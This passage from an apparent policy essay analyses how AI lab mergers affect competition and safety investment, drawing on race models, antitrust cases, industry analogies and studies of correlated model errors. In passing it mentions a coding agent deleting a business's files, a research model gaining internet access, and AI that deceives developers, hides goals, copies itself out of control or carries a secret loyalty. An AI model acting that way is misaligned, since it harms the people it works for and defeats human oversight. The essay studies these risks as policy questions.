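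Other cases suggest the feud may not be the only explanation. In 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, though he also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Google and other customers left Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in the company. To learn more, a researcher would need to compare many coding tools before and after a change of owner. The most useful comparison would be between tools bought by labs and those bought by companies with no models of their own.

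### Influence without control

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was plainly a merger. Whether a partnership counts as one depends on how much influence it gives.

British law recognises three levels of power over a company. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect the company's commercial policy. The next is *de facto control*, the power to determine that policy in practice. The highest is a *controlling interest*, which usually means a majority of the votes. Reaching any of these levels can count as a merger, and so can moving up from one to the next.

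The British authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded that Microsoft already had a high level of material influence over OpenAI. According to Vaithyanathan, this influence came from the billions Microsoft had invested, its informal access to OpenAI's leadership, its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and its position as the only supplier of computing power. But Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, too long ago for the authority to review, so the authority had to decide whether changes since then had given Microsoft control.

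The authority decided in 2025 that they had not. It put particular weight on signs that OpenAI was becoming less dependent. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, arranged a bank loan facility, and renegotiated its contract so that it could build computing capacity with other companies.

This reasoning seems right as a matter of law, since a company that can find other suppliers and investors is harder to control. But the decision did not establish that the partnership was harmless, because the authority never reached the question of whether it reduced competition. The later evidence does not clearly settle that question either. Vaithyanathan regards Microsoft's 27% stake and revised contract as the same dependence in a new form, but this understates the change, because OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere without first offering the business to Microsoft.

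The British authority also found that its merger powers did not cover Amazon's partnership with Anthropic or Microsoft's with the French developer Mistral. In 2026, Brazil's authority reached the same conclusion about the Mistral deal. German officials concluded that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI was not subject to merger control because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first invested.

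The Clayton Act can apply to the purchase of any part of a company's shares, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had broken the law by holding 23% of General Motors, because the stake had helped it win GM's orders for paint and fabric ahead of other suppliers. An American authority could use the same reasoning against a cloud company's stake in an AI lab, but it would have to show that the stake was likely to shut out other suppliers or weaken competition between models. The FTC didn't try to establish either in its study.

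## Does consolidation raise or lower investment in safety?

Studies of prices and research leave out *safety investment*, meaning the staff, computing power and time a developer uses to find and reduce harm from its models. Time can be the hardest of these to spare, because a rival may release first while the developer is still testing a finished model.

A merger could raise or lower a lab's investment in safety. A lab with fewer rivals loses less by delaying a release for more testing, so it may be more careful. But it also has less need to win customers by being reliable, and customers who dislike its safety record have fewer alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, supports the first argument, noting that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

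### A race in which caution costs time

The standard model behind the first argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

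Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

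*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, three choose 1/3 and five choose 1/5. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% and then 80%. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

The model has different formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 0.5, they give these probabilities of disaster:

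| What each team knows | *μ* | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams makes a disaster less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

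### Which labs merge

Armstrong and colleagues treat a merger as the removal of one team, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge. But a merger can also change how far ahead the leader is. In their model, when every team knows every team's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level equal to its capability lead over the second team divided by *e*.

Two mergers that leave the same number of labs can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose *e* is 1 and three labs have capabilities of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If it buys the second lab and gains no capability, its lead grows to 0.5 and the probability falls to 50%. If the second and third labs merge instead, and pooling their skills raises their capability to 4.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the probability rises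 to 90%.

The model is also very simple. Teams choose their level of safety once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers or regulators. Real labs release several AI models a year and can respond to what their rivals do.

### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss. Each also wants to beat the others to a commercial prize.

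A lab in this model keeps speeding up until one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize is a fraction *π* of what is at stake, here a half, and *κ* measures how much a faster lab improves its chance of winning it, here about 7.5% a month. With three labs, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25%. A single lab would slow down for a benefit of only 0.25%.

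| Number of labs | Benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two | 4.25% | 11% | Just over 52% |
| Three | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 12.25% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

By these figures, a merger that leaves three labs helps only a little, and one that leaves two helps about a third as much as a common rule for three labs would.

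These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability for three racing labs is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Other recent models also support having fewer labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. When there are many firms, they may keep racing even though they expect to lose by it, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two competitors push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

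A merger could also help by giving each remaining lab more money. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make the outcome safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The lead authors told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that one possible policy is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

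A merger doesn't make labs bear the harms they cause to others, so even a single remaining lab would consider only its own losses when deciding how much to invest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and that developers have less reason to prevent harm that is hard to trace back to them.

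### Safety that customers notice

The race models leave out customers who choose a product because it is safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies less serious failures, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. In its setup, one AI developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, which can add their own safety training. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit.

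A merger can remove a company's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose two travel agencies use chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice. One agency can spend $3 million on safety training that saves it $2 million in accident costs and brings it $2 million of profit from customers who switch from the other agency. It gains $1 million, so it pays for the training. If one company owned both agencies, the $2 million from switching customers would only move from one agency to the other. The training would lose the company $1 million, so the company would skip it.

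Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little when its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that saves its business customers $10 million in total. If it can raise its fees by only half of that saving, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't invest. A vertical merger might reduce this problem, since a developer that owned its customers would keep more of the benefit. But the main model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether two competing developers would do better.

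These results can be consistent with the race models because the two concern different kinds of harm. A business notices when a coding agent deletes its files, and it can switch to another lab. It is much less likely to notice weak protection against the theft of a dangerous model. After a merger, a lab might therefore spend less on ordinary reliability but be more willing to delay releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

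A dominant lab could also be harder for customers and governments to discipline. If most companies depended on one lab, customers could not credibly threaten to leave, and a government would hesitate to suspend its service. Officials would also have fewer other labs to compare it with. The race models do not include these problems.

### Nuclear reactors under new owners

American nuclear power is a rare case in which ownership changed and researchers could measure safety. Beginning in the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. The industry also consolidated, and the three largest companies came to control a third of nuclear capacity.

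In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) associate the combined effect of new owners, deregulation and consolidation with a 10% improvement in operating performance, worth $2.5 billion a year. The improvement came mainly from shorter outages. In a preliminary draft, Davis and Wolfram (2011) attributed very little of the improvement to consolidation.

More output could have come at the expense of safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

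Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later corrected several problems with the data and methods behind this result and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think the sales made reactors less safe, but it doesn't firmly establish that they improved safety.

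The nuclear plants' new owners had a strong financial reason to avoid accidents. Before deregulation, utilities could pass much of the cost of a poorly run plant on to their customers. Afterward, shareholders bore that cost (Picker 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*). Each extra hour of operation earned about $120,000 in profit, so a week's shutdown cost roughly $20 million.

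Hausman thinks this incentive depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The incentive is weaker for the worst accidents, because a company's liability is capped and it doesn't bear their full cost. It is also weaker for plants close to retirement, which have less future profit to protect. Hausman can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and assumes that it rises and falls with the smaller incidents.

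### Dialysis clinics and hospitals

Dialysis clinics had much worse results. Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, followed more than 1,200 independent US clinics that large chains bought. After the purchases, the clinics gave patients larger doses of drugs that Medicare, the public insurer, paid well for. They also replaced nurses with less-skilled technicians and put fewer patients on kidney transplant waiting lists. More patients were hospitalized, and more died.

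Some of the clinics the chains bought were local competitors, but greater market power did not explain the decline in quality. The chains had introduced their own practices at the clinics they acquired. An acquisition can therefore lower safety even when the number of local competitors stays the same.

Hospitals fall between these cases. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 acquired US hospitals with nearly 2,000 others. Patients rated their care somewhat worse after an acquisition, but deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not clearly change. The benefits, like the savings from hospital mergers, were smaller than supporters usually claim.

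Competition can improve hospital care when prices are fixed. A 2006 reform gave English patients more choice of hospital while the government set the prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that patients became less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition. The study measured the effects of a rule change, not a merger, but it supports the argument that companies compete on quality when they can't compete on price.

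The differences between these industries probably stem largely from what regulators punish and what owners get paid for. A reactor that shuts down stops earning money immediately, and inspectors work on site. A dialysis clinic got paid for treatments and drugs even if its patients did badly, and patients could hardly tell whether a different clinic would have kept them healthier. New owners who pursue profit more effectively can therefore improve safety at reactors and harm it at dialysis clinics.

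An AI lab loses sales when its service fails, much as a nuclear operator does when a reactor fails. But customers can't easily observe the risk of a rare catastrophe, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Without a regulator that can inspect labs and stop dangerous work, the nuclear results are a weak reason to expect a merged lab to be safer.

### What AI developers spend, and when they wait

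AI developers don't publish safety spending in a form that outsiders can compare, so Gan had to assume that labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Deciding what to count is part of the difficulty, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.

Announcements are poor evidence of how much a developer invests in safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that much computing power.

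Safety spending is also a poor measure of risk unless we know how fast the lab is moving. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% at all three labs lets them race faster, and they increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

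Delays are easier to observe. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

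OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases.

These cases are evidence that delay is possible despite competition. OpenAI had strong rivals and still gave up a planned release. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and both decisions came soon after the heads of competing labs had publicly supported slower development, which may have made it easier to wait. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited longer with fewer competitors, and outsiders rarely hear about delays that a lab considered and rejected.

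No study has yet measured a merger's effect on safety spending at an AI developer. To do so, a researcher would need records of staff, computing power and testing time from before and after the deal, and the same records from labs that didn't merge. Counting how often failed tests led to a delay would also help, because a merged lab could keep its safety team but start overruling it.

### Could labs be as careful without merging?

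Even if a merger made labs more careful, the benefit would be merger-specific only if they couldn't achieve it some other way.

The simplest alternative is for one lab to slow down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can lead competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs adopts the very slow pace that a common rule would set, the others cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring.

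Labs can also share safety research without merging, by publishing it. A method for detecting deception in one lab's models may work in another's. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. They race somewhat faster in response, so the probability falls only to 66%, which is still most of the reduction.

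In the same model, publishing capability research would eliminate the race if every lab released each discovery immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign competitors would see them too.

Regulation is another option, and nuclear power provides some evidence for it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactor licensing, found that a 10% longer review before a reactor began operating was associated with about 4% fewer safety incidents later. The study controls for many differences between reactors, but others it didn't account for could still explain the result.

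Safety rules can reduce competition. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard raises safety investment, but that a very strict one lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market. An overly strict rule could therefore cause some of the consolidation it was meant to make unnecessary.

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chip company Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in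 his model it can reduce risk through better safety work but doesn't slow the race.

### The proposals to slow down together

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to *pace the frontier*, or slow the development of more capable models so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development.

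Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention or a merger. In their model, each firm's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's technology improves. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and technology that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose that a year of full-speed progress adds 50% to a firm's profit, and a year of its rival's progress takes away 30%. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research, which is half as fast, they grow by 10%. If racing also carries a constant risk of disaster, the slower pace is better for both when that risk is above 10% a year.

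A risk just above 10% doesn't guarantee that the firms will slow down. Both racing and restraint can be stable at that level, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only at much higher levels of risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm has more reason to cheat if it can build a large lead before its rival finds out. In the example, when the risk is between 10% and 25% a year, restraint lasts only if the firms discover each other's progress soon enough. Above 25%, restraint can last no matter how long discovery takes, because getting ahead is too dangerous even for the firm that does it.

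Armstrong and his co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information: teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. The results differ because those teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits AI labs better, provided that outsiders can verify what the labs are building internally.

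Distrust can also lead firms to race until disaster strikes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that this may happen if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster detection can make things worse for a while, because a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

In November, Amodei published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

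### The antitrust dispute

An agreement between competitors to slow down closely resembles an agreement to limit output, which US antitrust law usually forbids. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government to mediate or issue waivers. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive information when it concerns safety.

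Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on September 18. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They argue that slower progress may hurt paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want an injunction and triple damages.

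The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of internal documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

Publicly supporting a slowdown isn't necessarily agreeing to one, and the companies kept releasing models that autumn. But the suit could still discourage useful cooperation, because a lab's lawyers may advise against discussing release dates at all, even when two labs have found the same dangerous flaw.

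US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to take a position before consulting the rest of the administration. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name", as Yildirim reports.

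Their suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel would also want its members to spend less on improving their products, and the leading labs would benefit from rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow. One way to tell safety cooperation from a cartel is to look at what the labs agree on. Shared tests, warnings about dangerous flaws and limits on particular kinds of training clearly relate to safety, unlike agreements about prices or the number of customers.

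Some cooperation may already be legal. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards work rather than automatically condemning them. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some of AI labs' security and safety work from antitrust law. The labs' regular meetings under the White House accord could raise the same antitrust questions, though the accord covers safety controls, not speed.

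These rules affect whether a safety benefit is merger-specific. Two labs that agree to slow down risk a lawsuit, but if they merge, one board can slow both research programmes without an agreement between competitors. The companies could then argue that merging was their only legal way to be more careful together. That argument is weak as long as the government can set a pace for every lab by law. In Gan's model, such a rule would reduce the danger about three times as much as a merger that reduced three labs to two, and customers would still have three labs to choose from.

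## Does the number of independent labs matter?

A merger between two frontier labs could have a downside even if it left prices and safety budgets unchanged, because there would be one fewer independent lab. Separate labs can pursue different research ideas, and their models may fail in different ways. Regulators and customers can compare one lab with another, and employees who object to their lab's decisions have somewhere else to work. But each extra lab is another organisation that could cause a serious accident.

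### Different research approaches

When nobody knows which research idea will work, it helps to try more than one. Suppose two labs are looking for a way to stop models from deceiving their users. Both work on a popular method that has a 50% chance of success, and one also tries an unusual method that has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one method works is 60%. If the labs merge, they no longer need two teams on the popular method, and they may also drop the unusual one. Both cuts would save money, but the second would lower the chance of success to 50%.

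Letina's *The road not taken* models companies choosing research projects and finds that a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the amount of duplicated work. Reducing duplication saves resources, so a narrower range of research isn't automatically worse for society. But duplicated work isn't always wasted, since one team may succeed with an idea that another handled badly.

Letina also finds that stronger competition between companies increases variety and reduces duplication. Variety therefore depends on both how many labs there are and how hard they compete.

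Several labs may also have much the same ideas. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that research teams working separately often make similar discoveries, and that much of the knowledge they start from is public. This probably applies to AI labs, which read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Food companies narrowed their product ranges after merging, but this is only indirect evidence of how two merged labs would direct their research.

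### Models that make the same mistakes

A business can use one company's model to check another's work, but this catches an error only if the second model doesn't make the same error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so the leading labs' models may be especially alike.

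A panel of many models can therefore contain much less independent information than its size suggests. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ* (zero if their errors are unrelated, one if they always fail together), the panel is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

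Newer models share mistakes too. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 difficult medical cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. The systems included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All seven failed 11 of the cases, often by missing the same thing in the same image. Some overlap was likely because the doctors had chosen cases that they expected to mislead AI. Given how rarely each system passed, all seven would have failed about six cases even if their failures had been independent.

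Comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

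Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to infer from models' internal activity whether they treated a claim as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with a different type of classifier it was slightly higher.

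Some groups of models are more diverse than others, though. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose responses were put together most differently. When the models in each group voted, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

These results suggest that losing one lab's models would usually reduce diversity less than the number of labs implies. But the studies mostly use questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about whether models from different labs would also share rarer and more serious faults, such as deceiving their developers.

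### When everyone relies on one model

Customers can be worse off when they all rely on the same model, even if it is better than what each of them used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen when companies hire staff.

Suppose two companies each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each company's own recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and otherwise put her second or third with equal probability. A computer program ranks her first 70% of the time. One company chooses first, and the other chooses from the two who are left.

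| | Both use their own recruiters | Both use the program |
|---|---|---|
| First company hires her | 60% | 70% |
| Second company picks her if the first didn't | 70% | 50% |
| One of them hires her | 88% | 85% |

When two companies hire separately, the second company's recruiters can correct the first company's mistake, but a shared ranking program repeats it. Each company still does better by using the program, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and together they make worse decisions. If the program ranked the best candidate first 80% of the time, one of the two companies would hire her 90% of the time, and sharing the program would improve their combined decisions. A merger that replaced two AI models with one better model could therefore help or hurt customers, depending on how much better the new model was.

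Having several models available doesn't fully solve this problem if the models rate people similarly. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each company used a randomly chosen AI model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

The overall loss may still be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that relying on a shared algorithm does not seem to be a grave risk there.

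### Comparisons and other employers

Suppose a lab tells a regulator that testing a new model for hidden goals would take six months, and that this is too long to wait. If another lab does a similar test in six weeks, the regulator has good reason to push back. With only one lab, officials would have to trust its account or find independent experts. Customers can make similar comparisons when they negotiate contracts.

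But comparisons reveal a problem only if at least one lab handles it better. If every lab skips a test, skipping it looks normal.

Competitors may also expose each other's misconduct. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rival developers have the expertise and incentive to do so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

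Other labs also make it easier for employees to object. A safety researcher who thinks a release is dangerous has more influence if she could move to a competitor, and she risks less by speaking up. Some people who disagree with their employer start a new lab, as the founders of Anthropic did after leaving OpenAI. Universities and government institutes also hire safety researchers, but few can offer access to a frontier model that is still in development. The effect of a single merger on employees' ability to object is hard to estimate, since researchers could still move to the remaining labs.

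### The unilateralist's curse

More labs can increase danger even if all of them want what is best for everyone. Suppose five labs could each release a model that would do great harm. Each lab studies the risks and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. If the labs judge independently, the probability that at least one releases it is 41%, compared with 10% if there were only one lab.

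*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. The most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much. The labs in the race model took risks to beat each other, but the unilateralist's curse doesn't require rivalry.

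Merging the labs would reduce the danger, but so would an agreement not to release a model that most of the other labs think unsafe. Bostrom and his co-authors favour a "principle of conformity" of roughly this kind. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

Having few labs can also keep useful technology from people. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, a single lab would withhold it one time in ten, while five labs deciding independently would all reject it only one time in 100,000.

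### One failure or all of them

Whether having more labs is safer depends largely on whether one lab's failure is enough to cause a disaster or all of them must fail. Suppose each lab relies on a safety method that has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that two labs both fail is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and the chance that at least one fails is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

Failures are unlikely to be independent if labs use similar methods. Gorbett and her or his co-authors' formula for two failures gives

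probability that both fail = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

when both labs have the same probability of failure *p* and the correlation between failures is *ρ*. With *p* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.4, close to the correlation in Kohli's panel, the result is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 17%.

The correlation between pairs of labs isn't enough to determine the answer for five labs, as Chen proves for any group of more than two models. The table therefore assumes that all five labs succeed or fail together 40% of the time, and that their results are independent the rest of the time.

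| | One lab | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, independent failures | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| All fail, correlation of 0.4 | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| At least one fails, independent failures | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| At least one fails, correlation of 0.4 | 30% | 43% | 62% |

When labs' failures are correlated, extra labs protect less against all of them failing, but they also add less to the risk that at least one fails. If the correlation were perfect, both risks would be 30% regardless of the number of labs.

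Fewer labs are better when a failure at any one of them is enough to cause harm, as when a lab loses control of a model that can copy itself or thieves steal a model that can help design weapons. Careful work at other labs might limit the damage but wouldn't prevent the failure. More labs are better when only one has to succeed, as in the search for a safety method that any lab could copy. They also help a hospital that checks one lab's model against another's, since it will miss an error only if both models make it.

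A merger would also change how likely each lab is to fail, which the table holds constant. If two labs with independent failures merged, the new lab would have to cut its failure rate from 30% to 9% to keep the risk of total failure the same. If the two labs' failures had a correlation of 0.4, a cut to about 17% would be enough. The merged lab could perhaps achieve part of that reduction by combining two safety teams or facing less pressure to rush.

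Most mergers would also leave several labs. Going from five independent labs to four lowers the chance that at least one fails from 83% to 76%, and raises the chance that all fail from 0.2% to 0.8%. In this example, one merger has only a modest effect on either risk.

### The case for and against a single project

Some people want to combine all Western work on AGI, which would go much further than a merger of two labs. Forethought considers how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

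A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams within it might still compete. Its effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time for caution, but China might respond by combining its own projects and speeding up. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project and shorten its lead.

A single project might be easier to protect from spies. It would have fewer security systems to defend, and probably more money and government help. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Governments could also help several labs improve their security without combining them.

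The security argument is weaker for an ordinary merger, because a thief who wants a frontier model can attack whichever lab has the worst protection. Merging two well-protected labs does not protect a third that is easier to break into. A merger could help if a well-protected lab bought the vulnerable one and secured its models.

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Nobody else in the West would have comparable AI, and the project would probably work very closely with the US government. The project would have less need to sell its best models, so the public might get worse access to them. Someone could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to a person or small group, because fewer outside experts could detect it. Rules could require the project to license its models to many companies and submit to outside checks, but a government could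 reverse those rules more easily than it could eliminate several independent competitors.

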